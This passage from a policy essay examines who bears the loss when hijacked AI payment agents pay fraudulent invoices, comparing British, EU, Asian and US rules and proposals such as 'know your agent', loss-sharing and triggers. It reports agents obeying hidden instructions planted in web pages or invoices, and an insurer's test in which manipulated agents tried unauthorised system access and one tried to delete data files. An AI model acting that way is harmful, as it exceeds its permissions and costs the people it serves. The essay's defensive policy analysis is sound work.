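- Firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.
- Firms should consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

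Licensing could matter most to Ewa. If her agent's developer needed a licence as a payment initiation service provider, it would have to identify itself to her bank with every payment and might have to repay the bank for any payment she hadn't authorised. The FCA has said it will use its powers against unlicensed services if necessary.

Letting each bank decide whether to accept agents is cautious, but it could backfire. If banks refuse to deal with agents openly, some customers will give an agent their password, which leaves the bank with less information and the customer with a weaker claim. RUSI reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned in October of "rogue agents" and told customers to understand how liability might transfer to them.

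A few days later, the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers and described good and poor practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). On 2 December, RUSI still found the position on refunds unclear.

### The European Union, Singapore and Hong Kong

The British regulations of 2017 implemented an EU directive, so European courts would face the same question about consent. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the directive, under which payment firms would refund customers deceived by criminals who pose as their bank. Payment of a false supplier's invoice would not qualify, whether the invoice fooled Ewa or her agent.

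The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 26 covers consumer contracts that AI agents conclude. According to Chargeflow, it would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. It concerns what an agent buys and for whom, so it may do little for a consumer whose agent pays a thief.

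Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, which advises companies to limit what an agent can do and to keep people accountable for it. Under separate rules in force since December 2024, banks and telephone companies must cover certain phishing losses if they failed in set duties, but not payments that the victim authorised. Those rules also fit poorly when an agent pays a false invoice, because nobody has stolen the customer's login details.

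In August 2024, Hong Kong's monetary authority told banks what it expected when they use generative AI with customers, including accountability at senior level. The circular covers the bank's AI, not the customer's. The banking industry's code protects customers from unauthorised transactions unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, so protection again depends on whether the customer authorised what the agent did.

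Sorted by legal form, few of these measures change the law for agents.

| Measure | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong circular on generative AI | August 2024 | Statement of expectations |
| Singapore framework for AI agents | January 2026 | Statement of expectations |
| CMA guidance on AI agents | 2026 | Extension of consumer law |
| FinCEN proposal on AML programmes | April 2026 | Proposed new law, not specific to agents |
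| Joint statement of the four British regulators | 30 October 2026 | Statement of expectations |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | 11 November 2026 | Proposed new law |
| British regulators' letter to ministers | 16 November 2026 | Statement of expectations |
| FCA expectations | 24 November 2026 | Statement of expectations |

The only extension in the table concerns how businesses treat consumers, not who bears the loss from a stolen payment. A statement of expectations can influence how banks and developers behave, and the ombudsman may take it into account, but it does not by itself give Ewa a right to get her £950 back.

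## Should rules on AI agents be written before the crime arrives?

Criminals have been hijacking AI agents since 2025, but not yet routinely, so a rule on agents' payments adopted soon could still come before the crime becomes routine. Being early is not reason enough to adopt one, since FATF's one-sentence standard on digital cash was also early and had no visible effect. Some officials and lawyers want to clarify the existing rules, others want new rules for agents, and others want to wait for evidence of harm.

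### Clarify the existing rules

The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 took this position. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it found the regulatory framework still fit for purpose. It recommended laying the foundations for agentic finance and adapting the regulatory perimeter, the line between firms that do and don't need a licence. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months. A&O Shearman expects the main duties on firms and senior managers to stay the same, with an explanation of how they apply to autonomous AI. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, similarly asked international regulators to stay technology-neutral and not to turn their examples into prescriptive rules.

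Regulators can clarify existing rules quickly and with few resources, without first defining an AI agent. FinCEN applied its rules to Bitcoin this way in 2013, years before most other governments acted. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator wrote the requirement that a fraudster deceive "a consumer", so it could use this month's consultation to say that deceiving a customer's software counts too. Ewa, the joinery owner whose agent paid a false £950 invoice, would then very probably get her money back.

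But a regulator can only clarify what the law leaves open. In the 1970s, prosecutors tried to stretch the mail-fraud law to cover stolen credit cards and lost. In the United States, the most natural reading of Regulation E leaves Grace, whose agent paid a fake electricity bill, with the whole loss, so saying so clearly would help banks more than her.

The law may also fit less well as agents become more independent. According to TLT, another law firm, the review found that the rules on senior managers' responsibility would hold up while AI mainly assists people but come under strain as firms delegate more to it. *The Mills Review* acknowledges that "we don't know how far this goes". It proposes giving the FCA its own AI tools to spot risks that spread across firms.

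### Write new rules for agents

Pinsent Masons argues that laws written for payments started by people do not suit software that makes many payments on a person's behalf. The firm wants new rules on liability, authentication, fraud and consumer protection. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wants a legally traceable person behind every agent that operates in finance. The British government has not decided whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change. It asked that question in a July consultation, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026).

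The best argument for acting now is that payment firms are currently deciding how agents will identify themselves and what records they will keep. Collingridge's dilemma applies because each bank and shop that adopts a design makes it more expensive to change. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act is the best precedent. Congress settled who would pay for losses from stolen cash cards while cash machines were still scarce, and banks built the rest of the network knowing that they would pay for most of those losses.

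### Know your agent

The best-known proposal borrows its name from "know your customer". Gordon (2026), in *Know your agent*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant. Bian said a financial firm needs to find out who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. For Ewa's workshop, a scheme of this kind might work as follows:

1. The developer gives the agent an identifier and a cryptographic key. The agent signs each payment request with the key, so Ewa's bank can tell that the request came from that agent.
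2. The bank, which already knows Ewa, records that the agent acts for her business. If something goes wrong, the bank and the police know whom to ask.
3. Ewa sets limits on what the agent may do, and the bank or the agent's provider enforces them. Ashfords suggests maximum amounts, approved payees, an end date, circumstances in which the agent must ask again, and a reliable way to withdraw its authority.

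Neither the identifier nor the link to Ewa would have stopped payment of the false invoice. The hijacked agent was Ewa's own, it had the right key, and it acted for a business the bank knew. The payment was also below her £1,000 limit. It would have failed only if she had restricted the agent to her suppliers' verified bank details, or if the bank had asked her to confirm the new ones. Limits on what an agent can do therefore matter much more against hijacking than identity does, although the name "know your agent" emphasizes identity.

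Knowing who is behind an agent is more useful against laundering, because it gives investigators a person to question. But launderers already pay people to open bank accounts for them and could pay people to register agents too. They could also give an agent an ordinary password and let the bank assume a person was typing. Under a registration rule, mostly honest users would register their agents, much as some exchanges registered after FinCEN's 2013 guidance while BTC-e ignored it.

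The firm that moves the money also needs to know an agent's limits. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a November conference of The Clearing House, an American payments company that large banks own. It notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Sending the bank a record of the customer's instructions would fix this but reduce the customer's privacy. Ashfords warns that records of an agent's decisions may reveal spending habits or financial vulnerability. In 1998, a quarter of a million Americans objected to a less intrusive measure.

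### Sharing the losses

Some thefts will get past any limits, and somebody has to bear the losses. Freshfields suggests that regulators might copy the British refund rules for APP fraud. Under those rules, Ewa's bank would refund her and recover half from the fraudster's bank, so each would pay £475, or slightly less if her bank made the optional deduction.

Neither bank chose the AI model, though, and tests show that some models are much easier to hijack than others, so a rule could make the developer pay a share. If the developer and the two banks paid equal thirds, each would lose about £317, and a developer whose agents kept obeying hidden instructions would have a reason to fix them. This works only if there is a developer with money to pay, and there may not be one if Ewa runs free software on her own computer.

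Ashfords thinks liability for an AI agent's actions should depend on the permissions, the safeguards and how each party behaved. It argues that few people will trust agents if users bear the loss from everything an agent was technically permitted to do, and that useful services may become uneconomic if providers pay for every result a user did not expect.

That is fair but hard to apply, because someone must investigate each party's conduct over sums as small as £950. Regulation E avoids the problem by ignoring carelessness. A similarly simple rule for agents would make users liable for payments within limits they had set, and firms liable for payments outside them. Ewa would get nothing back if her only limit was £1,000 an invoice, but a full refund if she had listed approved payees. Many users will never change the default settings, so the defaults would decide most cases. Regulators would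 need to set them or at least approve them.

### The hearing in Congress

The US House Financial Services Committee discussed AI agents on 2 September 2026 at a hearing on the economy in general, titled "Strengthening the American Economy: Promoting Growth, Opportunity, and Prosperity" in the committee staff's memo (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). Agents came up mainly through Heath Tarbert, president of Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USD Coin.

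PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* describes the exchanges. Tarbert said agents need payment systems that run at all hours. Without American stablecoin rules, he said, agents might use offshore coins with weaker backing, or another currency might become the usual one for payments between machines. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether the programs that would release such payments automatically needed more work, and Tarbert answered, "Absolutely." Foster said the first thing one agent would ask another is "Who the heck are you?"

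In the written testimony *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Tarbert (2026) describes agents that pay within limits set by people and says they do not remove the need for legal identity, human accountability or supervision. Circle has built infrastructure for payments by agents, so it would profit if agents used regulated American stablecoins. That financial interest does not make Tarbert wrong about offshore coins, since criminals did choose Tether over coins whose backers waited for approval.

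Other witnesses spoke about AI more generally. Kathleen Kraninger of the Florida Bankers Association asked regulators not to expect small banks to check simple AI tools the way large banks do. Darrick Hamilton, chief economist of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, said this was "especially not the time" to go without prudent controls and consumer protections.

The PYMNTS account doesn't mention any discussion of who should pay when a thief tricks an agent. Foster had raised that question at a hearing in June, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Paige Pidano Paridon of the institute, which represents large American banks, answered that Congress and regulators should carefully consider all the implications, including who counts as the consumer when an agent pays. That is sensible, but banks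 also benefit from delay, because under current rules customers would probably bear most of these losses.

### The Financial Stability Board's report

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a draft report on AI in June 2026. The FSB warned that AI agents' mistakes may spread quickly and that "overriding, redressing, or remediating these actions can be difficult or impossible for humans" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026).

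The draft resembles "know your agent" applied to a financial firm's own agents. According to TechInformed, the draft advises firms to give each of their agents an identifier and to list the actions that are prohibited or need a person's approval. For payments, it advises firms to consider requiring one or two people to approve large sums, restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, and recording what the agents did.

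FSB (2026) said that its twelve practices were not an international standard and did not prescribe an approach. The final version, published on 15 October, says more about agents but is still voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It includes a case in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

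The practices are for financial firms that use AI themselves, so they do little for Ewa, who bought her agent from a software company. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) describes how, on the same day in November, officials in different parts of the world raised the problems of keeping firms accountable for their own agents and telling whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

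### The payment firms' own standards

Companies have moved faster than governments. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents, but only 41 percent of merchants were highly confident about who would be liable. On 6 September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, Ant's global payments arm, announced that they were working on a shared way for their systems to recognise trusted agents. They are working through an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. In November, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) described trials by Visa, by BILL and Billtrust, which handle payments between businesses, and by Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit.

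Visa and Mastercard also sell products for managing the risk from agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). A company that helps decide which agents others should trust could favour agents that pay through its own network. Visa's 1995 proposal on who could issue electronic money would have similarly favoured its member banks. But the card networks know a great deal about fraud, and they lose business if people are afraid to let agents pay.

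A network's standards apply by contract and only on that network, so they would not have covered Ewa's bank transfer. The Payments Association's *The rise of agentic AI payments* points out that transfers between accounts lack chargebacks, which let cardholders get disputed payments reversed, and argues that this matters more when software is paying.

### Wait for evidence

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, has come closest to this position. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), the committee judged in April 2026 that firms were not yet using agents in a way that created systemic risk and that existing regulation was flexible. It asked the Bank and the FCA to study the risks and did not call for legislation.

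The best case for waiting is that early rules often target the wrong thing, as FATF's standard on digital cash and the E-Money Directive did. Shaping Tomorrow adds that card networks wrote their own standards for chip cards and online identity checks before supervisors stepped in, and the system coped. But it also notes that a person still started each of those payments and the rules on liability were settled, and neither is true with agents. The committee also warned that firms might ignore the costs that extra payment fraud imposes on others.

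The committee was looking for dangers to the whole financial system. A fraud that took £100 million from small businesses would not threaten it, so the committee's view is a much stronger argument for delaying rules on bank stability than for delaying rules on refunds.

Britain waited for evidence before acting on APP fraud, and it went badly. In 2016, the Payment Systems Regulator declined to make banks liable. It wanted better data first, but it had no rule ready for when the data came, and binding refunds took another eight years. From 2020 to 2023 alone, victims lost about £1.95 billion and banks returned about half of it. Waiting poses a similar problem today, because data on AI agents' payments are so thin that a crime wave could begin without showing up in them.

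### How agents compare with earlier cases

The six conditions that went with early rules in the past mostly hold for AI agents.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Rules that describe an activity | Partly: AML duties apply whoever starts a payment, but refund rules assume a person |
| An agency able to interpret old law | Yes in Britain; less clearly in the United States |
| An intermediary | Usually, but not between two unhosted wallets |
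| A known crime spreading to new technology | Yes: false invoices are much older than agents |
| A commissioned study | Yes: the Mills Review |
| A conspicuous launch | Yes: Meta's Muse, among others |

This is at least as favourable as the position before the 1978 Act. It suggests that governments could write an early rule, but not that they should. Agents differ from digital cash and virtual currency in several ways, some of which strengthen the case for an early rule and some of which weaken it.

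Agents could spread faster than Mondex did, because they arrive as updates to software that people already use, while Mondex needed new terminals in shops. In a Cambridge survey that TechInformed cites, 52 percent of financial-industry respondents were already adopting agents. Crime could spread faster too, because a single poisoned web page can reach thousands of agents. Laundering through Bitcoin exchanges took at least three years to become routine after the first criminal uses, and regulators should not count on having as long with agents.

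The software is also general-purpose. In 1996 FATF could invite the main e-money companies to one meeting. The model that pays Ewa's invoices may also write her letters, so a law on "AI agents" could easily cover too much, as Proxmire's 1975 bill to pause electronic payments would have covered telephones. A law about starting payments on someone else's behalf would be safer. But people want agents for many purposes, so agents are unlikely to disappear as Mondex did, and the failure of digital cash gives little reason to expect the danger to pass.

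Finally, an agent with its own wallet may not need a regulated firm. Bitcoin users could also avoid one until they wanted ordinary money, but agents that buy services from one another in stablecoins would seldom need ordinary money. If the model is also free to download, there may be no developer to regulate either. "Know your agent" and loss-sharing would then have no firm to apply to, and Foster's traceable person would be a legal duty that nobody could check.

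### When does an early rule pay?

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Those in this example are invented. Suppose a wave of agent hijacking would cost victims £100 million a year, an early rule would prevent 30 percent of that, and the rule would cost firms £10 million a year. The rule saves £30 million in a year when the wave is running, but it costs £10 million in every year. For each year that waiting would leave the activity uncovered, the early rule pays if

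p × e × L > C

where p is the chance that the wave is running in that year, e is the share of losses the rule prevents, L is the yearly loss and C is the yearly cost. With these numbers the rule breaks even when p is one in three.

| Invented rule | Share prevented | Yearly cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-specific law | 30% | £10m | One in three |
| The same law, half as effective | 15% | £10m | Two in three |
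| Clarification of existing rules | 10% | £1m | One in ten |

The clarification does less good in a bad year, but it costs so little that it is worth adopting even if a bad year is much less likely. That is a strong reason to begin with it, and one that does not depend much on the exact figures.

For comparison, Britain's horizon-scanning centre was right 14 percent of the time when it flagged a medical technology as important. At those odds, the agent-specific law in the example would save £4.2 million a year on average, less than half its cost. The odds for agent hijacking are probably better, because the first thefts have already happened and the attacks have worked in tests.

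The break-even probability can be higher with real figures than with invented ones. Frontier Economics estimated that Britain's refund rules reduced scams by £73 million a year and cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. If regulators had adopted the same rules at the same yearly cost before the fraud became common, the fraud would have needed a 60 to 77 percent chance of becoming common for the rules to break even. The true threshold would have been lower, because part of the cost comes from handling claims, and there would have been few claims.

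The formula treats each year separately, so it leaves out how long a later rule would take to arrive. If the wave is certain to start in year five and a later rule would arrive two years after that, the early rule costs £60 million over the first six years and prevents £60 million of losses in the last two, so it breaks even. If the later rule took eight years instead of two, as Britain's refund rules did, the early rule would cost £120 million and prevent £240 million of losses.

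Even a popular law can be slow to take effect. Tarbert told Congress that the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law of July 2025, will take effect by 18 January 2027, and that its full ban on selling coins from unlicensed issuers will not apply until July 2028.

The formula also leaves out useful products that nobody builds because of the rule, which are as hard to count as the exchanges that never opened in New York. It assumes that a failed rule ends, but if the wave never came and nobody repealed the rule, the example would cost £200 million over twenty years. It doesn't account for criminals who switch to a method the rule doesn't cover, which lowers the share of losses the rule prevents. Nor does it count refunds as a benefit. Moving Ewa's £950 loss to her bank does not change the total, though for Ewa that is the purpose of the rule.

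### Between acting and waiting

Romano's remedy for crisis laws is an expiry date, which forces lawmakers to debate the law again, but they may simply renew it. Congress put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. A rule written in anticipation of a crime may also expire just before the crime arrives, before it has produced any results. A scheduled review that leaves the rule in force, like the one in the E-Money Directive, suits rules on AI agents better.

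Lawmakers can also write a rule now and set a trigger for it. The EU's 2023 regulation on stablecoins partly works this way, with stricter requirements for coins that meet several measures of size, such as 10 million holders or €5 billion in circulation. A loss-sharing rule for agents could take effect once reported thefts passed, say, £10 million in a year. Firms would pay little until then, and the years of argument over the rule would be finished before thefts became widespread. However, the firms that would bear the cost might also count the thefts, which would give them a reason to undercount. The official estimate of errors at British cash machines, for example, became realistic only after customers' lawyers began to ask about them.

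Trials let regulators watch a product on a small scale. The FCA has run a "sandbox" since 2016, in which firms test products on real customers under supervision. In the United States, the Financial Services Innovation Act of 2026 would create something similar, an idea that Congress has debated since at least 2019–20, according to Legis1. A small trial can show whether customers understand an agent's limits, but it reveals little about crime, because thieves have no reason to target a few hundred users. A trial should therefore include paid attacks on the agents by skilled testers, since deliberate testing exposed the weakness at the life insurer.

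Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of the middle courses, and triggers depend on it. Banks would mark the payments that agents start and report thefts involving those payments to one body, which would publish the totals. Supporters of early rules and supporters of waiting could then argue from the same figures. The form would have to be short and specific, because American banks that feared penalties after 1985 seem to have reported a great deal that nobody needed. Reporting would miss cases where customers give their agent a password without telling the bank.
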